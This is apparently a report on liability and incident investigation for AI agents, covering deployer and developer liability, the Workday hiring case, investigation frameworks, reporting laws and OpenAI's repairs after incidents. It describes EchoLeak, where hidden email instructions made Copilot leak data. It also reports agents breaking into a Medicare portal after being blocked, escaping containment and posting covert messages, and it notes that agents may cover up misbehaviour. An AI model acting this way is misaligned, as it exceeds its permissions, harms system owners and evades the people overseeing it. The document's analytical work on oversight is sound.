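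The proposal still has supporters. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called its withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act tells companies what they must do, and victims also need a way to claim compensation when companies fail to do it.

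### Recourse and the supply contract

Suppose the tenant claims the €9,000 from the landlord, and a court would divide the blame equally between landlord and developer. The landlord would expect to recover €4,500 from the developer. But the supply contract limits the developer's liability to the past year's fees, which were €1,200. If the limit is valid under national law, the landlord recovers €1,200 and bears the remaining €7,800.

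The result changes if the tenant sues the developer instead. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, and the tenant never signed this one. The developer pays €9,000, recovers the landlord's half, and bears the remaining €4,500. The final cost to each company therefore depends on which of them the tenant sues, although their faults are the same. A contract can also prevent the developer from bearing this cost, through an indemnity clause in which the landlord promises to cover claims that other people bring against the developer.

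The landlord might try to avoid the limit by taking over the tenant's claim, much as a French commune could take over a victim's claim against its mayor. The directive allows a claim by a person who has succeeded to the injured person's right. National law determines whether the landlord has done so and whether the contract still binds the landlord.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product can validly waive recourse against the supplier for defects in that software, provided the supplier was a small or very small enterprise when it put the software on the market. This protects a ten-person firm from a claim that could ruin it. The rule does not cover waivers in favour of a large model provider, and national law determines whether those are valid.

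Insurance may not cover the remaining loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of a model provider, because one defect in a widely used model could produce claims from many policyholders at once. The exclusion is prudent for insurers, but it could mean that neither the developer nor the insurer covers a deployer for an error that began in the model.

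### A vendor as its customers' agent

Some victims sue the developer because they never find out what the deployer did. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and their agents. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control. In Mobley's case the term refers to Workday, which acts through its software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let him argue that its software put certain groups at a disadvantage and that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software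 was "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than simply applying the employers' criteria.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) supports the ruling and answers the objection that employers cannot control software whose workings they cannot see. Under the common law, a client can be a professional's principal without controlling the professional's judgement. Employers keep the right to end the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. By the same reasoning, a deployer that cannot explain its agent's decisions still controls whether the agent keeps making them.

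This theory does not make every vendor an agent. Judge Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty. The employer makes that decision, using a tool the maker supplied. Chang would also exclude a developer that only publishes a model's weights for employers to run themselves.

Software that recommends candidates to a recruiter is harder to classify. Chang would look at whether recruiters really exercise judgement, and would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow its recommendations. The kettle employee's ten-second approval would count for little under that test. A practical weakness of the test is that the vendor's liability depends partly on how carefully its customers' staff work, which the vendor may be unable to observe.

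In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. The most recent ruling, in June 2026, let disability claims proceed, according to the law firm FMG Law, on the allegation that the software may rely on signs such as gaps in employment, which can accompany illness. These rulings only decide which claims may continue, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

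California went further in October 2025, when its employment regulations began to define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system. Chang expects contracts to allocate liability between vendors and employers, since Workday already negotiates indemnities with more than ten thousand customers. That works between large companies with lawyers, but a small employer that accepts standard terms has little bargaining power.

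The agency theory gives victims another defendant and does not release the employers. Mobley chose not to sue them.

### Whether a deployer can point to its supplier

Testard's worry that outsourcing makes it unclear who is responsible has some basis in French law. He notes that French administrative courts do not favour making several parties each liable for the whole of one loss, and that a public body is liable only for its own faults. The victim of an outsourced system may therefore have to pursue the public body and its supplier separately, without being able to rely on the rule on combined fault. Testard adds that digital records should make errors easier to trace, but that some of the companies involved will know how to hide their part in them.

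There is a fair case for letting the deployer blame its supplier. If the landlord tested the agent, set an alarm for low temperatures and read every message, it did what a competent landlord can do. Only the developer can retrain the model or correct the product for all its customers, and it has less reason to do so if deployers always pay. Holding deployers responsible regardless of the supplier's fault would also be hard on small organisations, which cannot examine the software they depend on.

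The case against excusing the deployer is that the tenant did not choose the developer and may not know its name. The deployer selected the supplier, signed the contract, gave the agent its access and benefited from its work. It could have negotiated better terms, bought insurance or kept a person in charge of the boilers. If blaming the supplier were a sufficient defence, an organisation could escape its duties by outsourcing the work, and victims of purely financial harm could have no one to claim from, because the directive does not cover their loss.

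The stronger position is that a supplier's fault should affect how the companies divide the cost, but should not excuse the deployer's own faults towards the victim. A defect in the agent does not excuse the landlord for ignoring two messages about cold radiators, and Railway's design fault does not excuse PocketOS for leaving its backups untested.

Under a fault rule, a careful deployer still owes nothing outside its contracts. The tenant can then seek compensation for the furniture from the developer, but somebody who has lost only money may get nothing from either company. A legislature could change this by making deployers liable without fault or by extending product liability to financial losses. Either change would make agents more expensive to use, including for organisations that use them well.

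## What each finding asks of an incident investigation

An organisation and its agent's developer can divide the cost of the harm only after somebody has established what each of them did. An investigator can often check for a design fault from a desk, because the agent leaves a detailed record of its actions. Evidence of an institutional fault is in rotas, emails and people's memories, and the organisation under investigation usually controls access to it.

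### The evidence for each finding

Suppose an investigator in the kettle case has the agent's complete log, its instructions and a working copy of the system. The investigator can use these to establish that the agent matched orders by product name, and that matching by product number would have paid the right people. To find out that customer-service staff had reported the problem months earlier, and why nobody read the mailbox, the investigator also needs the messages with their dates, the list of people with access to the mailbox, and interviews with the managers who set it up.

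| | Design inquiry | Institutional inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Which choice made this error likely? | Why did nobody prevent, notice or stop it? |
| Records | Activity logs, reasoning traces, model and software versions, change records | Earlier alerts and complaints, minutes, staffing plans, escalation rules, launch deadlines |
| People to interview | Engineers who built or configured the agent | People who received the warnings, could have stopped the agent or set the deadline |
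| How to test a finding | Rerun the task with one thing changed | Check each account against dated documents and other accounts |
| What disappears first | Logs that the company deletes on a schedule | Memories, and reasons that nobody wrote down |

In an institutional inquiry, the investigator has to reconstruct who knew what and when. One way is to draw up a separate timeline for each person, showing only the information they had received by each date. This limits hindsight bias, because a warning looks more obvious to somebody who has read all the messages together. The investigator also needs to know who could have stopped the agent and what consequences they would have faced for doing so. An engineer may have had the authority to pause the refunds but little freedom to use it if a director had already promised customers their money by Friday.

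Investigators also need to treat the agent's own records with care. Ezell and colleagues warn that a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task before acting, does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may do something harmful for benign reasons, and that the right fix depends on the reason. A simple text filter might prevent a mistake from recurring, but a model that was deliberately subverting its developer would evade the filter. A design inquiry therefore needs follow-up tests as well as the incident log.

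Agents may also interfere with the evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing logs in a form that reveals unauthorised changes.

### Working back from the agent's error

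The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan is a method for the design inquiry. It treats an incident as the end of a causal chain. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same in every deployment. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. Both can lead to cognitive errors, which then lead to the harm. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent handled the task. An investigator who starts from the harm would work backwards through the chain.

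1. Locate the cognitive error. An agent has to observe its inputs, understand them, decide what to do and carry it out. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook a payment route that already exists in the code (observation), or fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision), or leave out the handling of errors (execution).
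2. Look for contextual factors in the task, the tools and the information. A support agent may give good personal advice until a limit on database queries blocks the customer's order history. It then falls back on generic advice, although nothing about the model has changed.
3. Look for system factors in the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. For example, users may have given higher ratings to agreeable answers than to correct ones, and training may then have reinforced agreeableness.
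4. Match each suspected cause to a record that could confirm it or rule it out. User prompts and tool records help with contextual factors, while change logs and scaffolding logs help with system factors. The reasoning trace and the agent's actions can help with all three categories.

In the refund run, the investigator could tell from the log whether the database had returned product numbers along with the names. If it had, the agent could have told the two kettles apart, and the investigator would ask why its instructions led it to ignore the numbers. If it had not, the investigator would first examine the query or the database.

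The fourth step depends on companies keeping the right records. Ezell and colleagues propose that the first report include redacted logs and the exact model version, and that companies keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. They accept that storage costs money and threatens privacy, so they suggest keeping logs for a limited period by default, and longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

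### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot's model would follow them and reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

The system factor was scaffolding that didn't filter out the malicious input or stop confidential information from being disclosed to an outsider. The contextual factor was an inbox that Copilot could read and strangers could write to. For the cognitive error, Ezell and colleagues leave open whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway.

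The two possibilities need different repairs. Clearer labelling of outside text might help a model that confuses the sources, but would do little for one that recognises the attack but obeys it anyway. Public information does not show which one occurred, so an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change records for Copilot's defences, including the later fix.

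That evidence would still not explain how Microsoft came to release Copilot with the weakness. Researchers had described hidden-instruction attacks in a 2023 paper that Ezell and colleagues cite, so the danger was public knowledge. Investigators of institutional fault would ask who at Microsoft assessed the danger, what tests they ran, and who accepted the remaining risk. The EchoLeak analysis does not cover these points.

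### The organisational level

Aviation investigators use a scheme that does have a place for them. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), published by Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann in 2000, sorts the causes of an accident into four levels. Ezell and colleagues cite it as a model from another field. The refund run could fill every level:

| HFACS level | Aviation example | In the refund run | Nearest category for AI agents |
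|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Organisational processes | Nobody had the job of reading the mailbox | None |
| Unsafe supervision | An inappropriate operation that supervisors planned | A manager let one employee approve a thousand payments from a short summary | None |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Environmental factors | Two kettles shared a name | Contextual and system factors |
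| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors | The agent drew up the wrong list | Cognitive errors |

According to the introduction to the agent framework, human-factors methods trace causes from organisational practices down to individual error. The framework starts with the system rather than organisational practices. Its appendix lists 46 possible causes: 17 system factors, 12 contextual factors and 17 cognitive errors. None concerns staffing, review, supervision, escalation or the response to a warning.

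Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. They aimed to identify what is peculiar to agents, and understaffing is not peculiar to agents. Some of the records they want, such as change logs and risk mitigation documents, could also lead an investigator to the people who approved a change. But an investigator who used the list as a checklist could complete it without asking about the mailbox.

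An investigator can use the agent framework for the lower levels and aviation's HFACS for the upper two. HFACS could not replace the agent framework, because it was made for human operators and has no category for training data or a system prompt.

### Leveson's CAST

HFACS provides categories but does not explain how the levels affect one another. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that does, called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). It treats an accident as a failure to control a dangerous process.

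The investigator first describes the loss and the safety rules that should have prevented it. The investigator then draws the control structure, a diagram with regulators and senior managers at the top, supervisors below them, and operators and equipment at the bottom. The diagram shows instructions passing down and reports passing up. For each person or body, the investigator works out what they were responsible for, what they did, what information they had, and what they believed was happening below them.

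The diagram runs from the organisation down to the machine, but Leveson advises investigators to start at the bottom and explain each level's behaviour partly by what came from the levels above it. They then examine the whole structure for problems that can't be seen at any single level, such as poor coordination or controls that weakened over time.

In the kettle case, the agent and the approving employee would be at the bottom. Above them is the customer-service manager, who believed the refunds were going well because no complaint had arrived. That belief was reasonable given what the manager saw, but it was wrong because reports went to an unread mailbox. An investigator using CAST would therefore go beyond concluding that somebody should have read the mailbox and examine the decision to launch an agent without making anyone responsible for telling managers how it performed.

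The method requires access to people at every level, including those who commissioned the inquiry, and two investigators may draw the structure differently. It also provides no rule for ranking the faults investigators find. That matters little to someone deciding what to repair, but a court dividing compensation would need another basis for doing so.

Investigators who use CAST still need a technical inquiry. They can ask a manager why a decision seemed right at the time, but they need logs and reruns to explain what the agent did.

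### What reporting rules and proposals cover

A company that has to report an incident will collect whatever the report requires, so the wording of the reporting duty affects what investigators later find. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions and set out the deadlines in EU and Californian law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadline for New York.

| Law | Events that a company must report | Deadline |
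|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer by a model that materially increases such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
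| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

None of these definitions mentions organisational causes. The European Commission's reporting template requires companies to state what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, but lets them leave the root cause for a final report. A company could truthfully answer both questions by naming a faulty model version. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models required a root cause analysis, but the passage that Ezell and colleagues quote concerns the system's outputs and the factors that contributed to them.

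Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form on which reporters have to describe suspected contributing factors, including organisational ones where they apply, and can tick boxes marked "Organisational context" and "Governance or policy gaps". Elsewhere on the form, reporters are instructed to describe what the system did and to avoid causal explanations, which should discourage statements such as "the agent went rogue". Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to preserve records of safeguards, oversight structures and the routes for approval and escalation.

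The boxes make the question of institutional fault harder to overlook, but the company still answers it about itself. Few companies will tick "Governance or policy gaps" in a document that a regulator or claimant might later obtain, especially when they can tick "Unknown" instead. The form is more likely to produce honest answers if somebody outside the company can check them.

METR wants independent researchers to lead root-cause investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the general proposal, which METR published on 28 July 2026. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like developers to remove part of the training data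 and test how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first.

METR's root-cause questions are mostly about the agent, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Interviews with staff could reveal an institutional fault, but the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, doesn't ask why managers missed a warning. The inquiry METR later carried out at OpenAI was narrower still.

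On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI the clearest institutional questions of the year. It requested a list of all incidents in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. It also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. An investigation cannot answer these questions about warnings, detection and scope from logs alone.

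### Why inquiries stop at the agent or at a person

Much of the bias comes from what evidence is available. Logs are ready within hours, but interviews take weeks and depend on people who may have a lawyer. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and his colleagues call the result "what you look for is what you find". An investigator with a million lines of agent activity and two short interviews will probably write mostly about the agent. Short deadlines make this worse, because a company that has to report in two days can describe a command and a credential but has hardly begun to establish who knew what.

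An investigator who gets past the agent may stop at the employee whose name is in the log, who then becomes a moral crumple zone. The decision to show only a short summary on the approval screen is harder to trace, because it may have emerged from several meetings. CAST reduces the risk of stopping at the employee by requiring investigators to explain why the employee's action seemed reasonable. "The employee had 18 seconds for each request and had never seen a wrong one" meets that requirement and leads the investigator to whoever set the workload, while "the employee was careless" does not meet it.

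People also hold back when they could lose their jobs for answering honestly. International aviation rules therefore make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and leave blame to other proceedings. The case for doing the same with AI agents is strongest for institutional faults, because so much of the evidence is known only to the people involved. For example, logs can't replace the on-call staff's own account of why they advised in June that OpenAI's test could continue.

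Staff reports also help to detect incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Trout and colleagues want the US standards institute NIST to run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental rule-breaking that they report promptly.

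One objection to blame-free inquiry is that it spares the guilty. An engineer who sabotaged an agent, or a director who suppressed a warning, could confess to a safety investigator and go unpunished. The victims might reasonably feel that the inquiry had done more for the company than for them.

People can still be held to blame when a safety investigation is kept separate from prosecution. NASA's system offers no protection for crimes or deliberate violations. After the Tempe crash, the safety board's inquiry did not prevent the prosecution of the car's driver, and police and prosecutors could gather their own evidence. Witnesses cannot expect immunity for what they did, but they have some assurance that a statement made to prevent the next accident will not become the main evidence in a trial.

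That protection should cover individuals more than organisations. A company also has reasons to stay silent, but if its records were protected, it could use a safety inquiry to withhold them from the people it had harmed. French service fault suggests how to avoid this, because the victim's claim does not depend on an official's confession. Under a similar rule, a court can use the organisation's records to hold it liable, and investigators can promise employees some confidentiality without depriving the victim of a claim.

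Confidentiality will not help if the organisation refuses to cooperate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports the argument of Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. They propose a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, with power to compel documents and testimony. It would act only when defined triggers were met, protect some confidential information and bring in outside experts such as METR. Such a body could question managers without the company's consent, which an invited researcher needs.

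### Late notice after the Medicare breach

An organisation can also commit an institutional fault after the harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, but the government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

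The agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

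A design inquiry would examine why the agent responded to a blocked route by looking for another, and why it ran without the usual safeguards. The weakness in the portal was a contributing factor on the government's side, but neither line of inquiry explains the delay.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore learned of the breach within 54 days and took at least 29 more to tell the agency. The first delay was in detection, and finding one intrusion among billions of runs is hard. During the second, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not tell the agency. Once the breach had happened, no change to the AI agent's training or permissions could have shortened those 29 days.

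The delay was risky even though the agent had apparently taken no personal data. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, so the portal had probably been open for nearly three months to anyone who found the same route. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It was reasonable to delay conclusions about what the agent had read until the investigation was complete, but that was a poor reason to delay a warning about the weakness, which OpenAI's email described in one sentence.

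OpenAI treats the breach and its response as separate failings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises because its models accessed government websites without authorisation, and says it should have handled its response better. It later told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", Information Age reports in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long", Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (2026).

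Services Australia was also slow. OpenAI had emailed the agency's inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinators learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. These delays were much shorter than OpenAI's, but they point to an institutional fault in how the agency handled outside warnings.

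The public can follow the agency's handling of the email almost hour by hour because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them. No comparable internal messages from OpenAI are public, so the 29 days remain largely unexplained. An investigator would want to know who could have authorised an earlier warning, whether anyone proposed one, and whether the company had any rule about notifying the owners of systems its agents had entered.

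Even if the breach had happened in the EU, California or New York, OpenAI might not have had to report it under the definitions in those places' laws. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The laws also mainly require reports to public authorities, and such a report does not by itself warn the owner of a vulnerable website. The form that Sidhu and colleagues propose has fields for the dates when an incident began, was detected and ended, but not for the date when the affected party learned of it. Adding that field would make a delay like OpenAI's visible.

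### An order of questions

The list below combines the agent framework, the organisational levels of HFACS and CAST, and the lesson of the Medicare breach. This combination is new, and no investigator has tried it. The list starts with the evidence that disappears fastest and goes on to causes beyond the first faulty setting or careless approval.

1. Which records are about to disappear, and who can preserve them today? These include logs, the model version and the state of each tool, but also staff messages and rotas.
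2. Who set the scope of the inquiry, and may the investigator follow the evidence to managers and suppliers?
3. What happened, in order, with each time marked as known, estimated or unknown? Explanations come later.
4. What did the agent do wrong, and by what standard: its instructions, its permissions or what the organisation wanted?
5. Which features of the task, tools, information, training, instructions or scaffolding could explain the error, and which record or rerun could rule each one out?
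6. Which specific choice would have prevented the harm, who made it, and what did they know when they made it?
7. What warnings existed, including near misses and similar incidents elsewhere, and whom had each one reached by what date?
8. Who could have stopped the agent, when, and what would stopping it have cost them?
9. Why did each important decision seem reasonable to the person who made it?
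10. What had the people above them decided, funded, rewarded or failed to ask about? The investigator repeats this question for each level of management, and for the supplier if there is one.
11. When did the organisation discover the harm, when did it tell each affected party, and who decided on any delay in between?

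## What each finding asks of oversight

When an investigator finds a design fault, engineers change the agent's training, instructions, tools or permissions, and they can check the change by rerunning the case. When the fault is institutional, managers change who sees warnings, who may stop a run, how the organisation approves changes, or how many agents one person supervises. Rerunning the case can't check those changes, so managers need drills to test what staff do now and audits to examine what they did before.

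### Repairs and how to check them

The pairings below follow from the definitions of the two faults and not from any published standard.

| Finding | Repair | Who must act | How to check it | If the finding was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design fault in the instructions | Rewrite the faulty line and any copies | The deployer's engineers | Rerun the failed task and similar ones | The error returns by another route |
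| Design fault in tools or permissions | Remove access the task does not need | The deployer, or the supplier of the tool | Try the forbidden action from the agent's own account | The agent loses useful access and the harm continues |
| Design fault in training | Correct the training tasks or rewards | The developer | Test the new version on tasks it has not seen | The deployer waits months for a repair that does not help |
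| Nobody read the warnings | Give a named person the job and a deadline | The managers of the teams that send and receive warnings | Send a test warning and time its progress | Staff report the same error promptly, again and again |
| Nobody felt able to stop the agent | Let on-call staff stop it without permission | Senior management | Hold an unannounced stopping drill | Staff can stop the agent, but it does the damage first |
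| Changes went live without review | Require a test and a second approval | The head of engineering | Audit a sample of recent changes | Releases slow down and the faulty setting stays |
| One person supervised too many agents | Add staff or cut the number of approvals | Whoever controls the budget | Plant harmless errors and count how many the supervisor catches | Costs rise and the agent proposes as many harmful actions as before |

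The number of reruns needed to test a repair depends on how often the agent used to fail. If it failed in one run out of five, 14 clean reruns are fairly convincing, because an unrepaired agent would pass all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8 to the 14th power). If it failed once in a thousand runs, similar confidence takes about 3,000 clean reruns. Removal of a permission is easier to check, since an engineer can log in as the agent and try to do what it should no longer be able to do.

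A drill can be just as simple. The retailer in the kettle case could send an invented complaint to the customer-service mailbox and time how long it takes to reach somebody who can pause the refund agent. That person would then pause the agent, and the retailer would check that it had stopped. Staff who expect a drill may behave better than usual, so the retailer would also need to audit a sample of real complaints from the past year to see where each one ended up.

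An organisation can sometimes correct a fault in one area by changing something in another. If a proper check takes one minute, the employee who has two hours a day to approve 400 actions would need six hours and forty minutes. The employer could fix this staffing problem by assigning four people for two hours each. It could also change the agent's permissions, letting it make enough small, reversible payments without approval that only 120 requests a day remain.

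### Patching the agent while warnings go unread

Suppose the retailer finds only the design fault. Its engineers make the agent match orders by product number and rerun the refunds, this time for the right thousand customers. The following spring, a supplier reuses an old product number for a new toaster, and the agent starts refunding the wrong people again. Customer-service staff notice on the first day and write to the same unread mailbox. If the agent pays 50 wrong customers a day and the accountants notice after 60 days, 3,000 people have received money by mistake. If somebody had read the mailbox every morning, the number would have been nearer 50.

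The engineers' rerun was accurate, but it only tested the error they already knew about.

OpenAI made much the same mistake before the attack on Hugging Face. Its responders repaired the package store, but the leaders in charge did not know that agents were cooperating to get out. According to OpenAI's timeline, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, which would have made the repair look successful. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents had found another way onto the internet.

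A patch is attractive because it has a clear end. An engineer can close the ticket, and a manager can tell customers that the company has fixed the problem. It is harder to say for certain that the company now listens to warnings.

### Adding committees while the permission stays

The opposite mistake can do harm sooner. In the invented example, an agent that tidies a company's storage has wide permissions and deletes customer records in 20 runs out of 100. The company decides that its oversight was weak. It sets up a monthly safety committee, requires a second signature for every new agent and appoints somebody to read staff reports, but it does not narrow the existing agent's permissions.

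If the agent runs 50 times a month, it will delete records about ten times before the committee first meets. If the committee then orders a switch to the newer model, which deleted records in 4 runs out of 100, the company can expect two deletions a month. Narrow permissions would prevent all of these deletions from the first day.

A competent committee would probably ask eventually why a tidying agent can delete customer records at all. But a committee also adds people who may each assume that someone else has checked. It is also slow compared with an agent. The deletion at PocketOS took the agent nine seconds.

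If a company misses a design fault, the same harm tends to recur, and if it misses an institutional fault, the next harm lasts longer. Neither mistake is always worse. A company that doesn't yet know which fault it has can start by narrowing the agent's permissions, because this may take only minutes and is reversible. It should then continue the inquiry even if the incidents stop.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

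OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident ends with a four-part plan covering security, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) and incident response. Three of the parts contain both kinds of repair.

| Part | Repairs to the agents and their surroundings | Repairs to how people work |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Less network access, stronger isolation, several independent barriers | Regular attempts to break through the barriers, partly by OpenAI's own models |
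| Monitoring | Automated review of agents' reasoning and actions; a tool for stopping runs | Alerts to staff at any hour; a rule on when they must pause a run |
| Alignment | More safety training; rewards that discourage cheating | Thresholds for intervening in training; tests for models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Incident response | None | Triggers for escalation; named teams; clear rights to pause, isolate, notify and restart |

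The pausing rule applies most directly to the staff's advice of 27 June to let the run continue. When a severe alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

It is harder to tell whether the other institutional repairs fit, because OpenAI has not explained why its staff gave that advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. If the staff had no rule, a clear one may be enough. If they were reluctant to interrupt an important test, OpenAI also has to make sure that doing so does not harm anyone's career.

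#### Progress since August

OpenAI began by restricting itself. By 19 August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial cost for a company that spends so much on computing.

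The plan had an early test on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. In July, agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alert. But in September the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

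If the 30-minute rule already applied, the run went on about two hours too long. The failed shutdown was a technical fault, but the delay afterwards may have been an institutional one, since somebody who acknowledges an alert can also check that the run has ended. Perhaps that person assumed the automatic shutdown had worked. A drill in which the shutdown is set to fail would show whether staff make that assumption.

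OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided to replace the model involved with one from a fresh training run. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would change how a company approves its own work, although OpenAI describes a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a distant goal.

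The promised tool for stopping runs arrived in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts output if the system goes down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), this second safeguard covers all research on OpenAI's most capable models, and the company is extending it to other research. The safeguard would not help if a monitor never sent the instruction to stop. An agent can also delete a database within 35 seconds, so it still needs narrow permissions.

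According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools, which was one of the aims it set in August. Models must also pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. Employees can propose incidents for public disclosure, but an internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, so the company still decides what outsiders learn.

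The best evidence of institutional change is a decision not to go ahead. In September OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, as ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records. The warnings reached people who could act on them and who accepted the commercial cost. But delaying a launch is a different decision from stopping a test at night. Results from drills in which on-call staff practise stopping a test would be better evidence of how they now behave than the written protocol is.

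### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

Organisations increasingly give work to teams of agents, in which agents may also serve as managers and reviewers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team acts as safely as a single agent running on the same model.

In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because a budget of $100,000 pays for treating only 14 of the 100 patients and discharging the other 86, which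 would miss at least half of the cases.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

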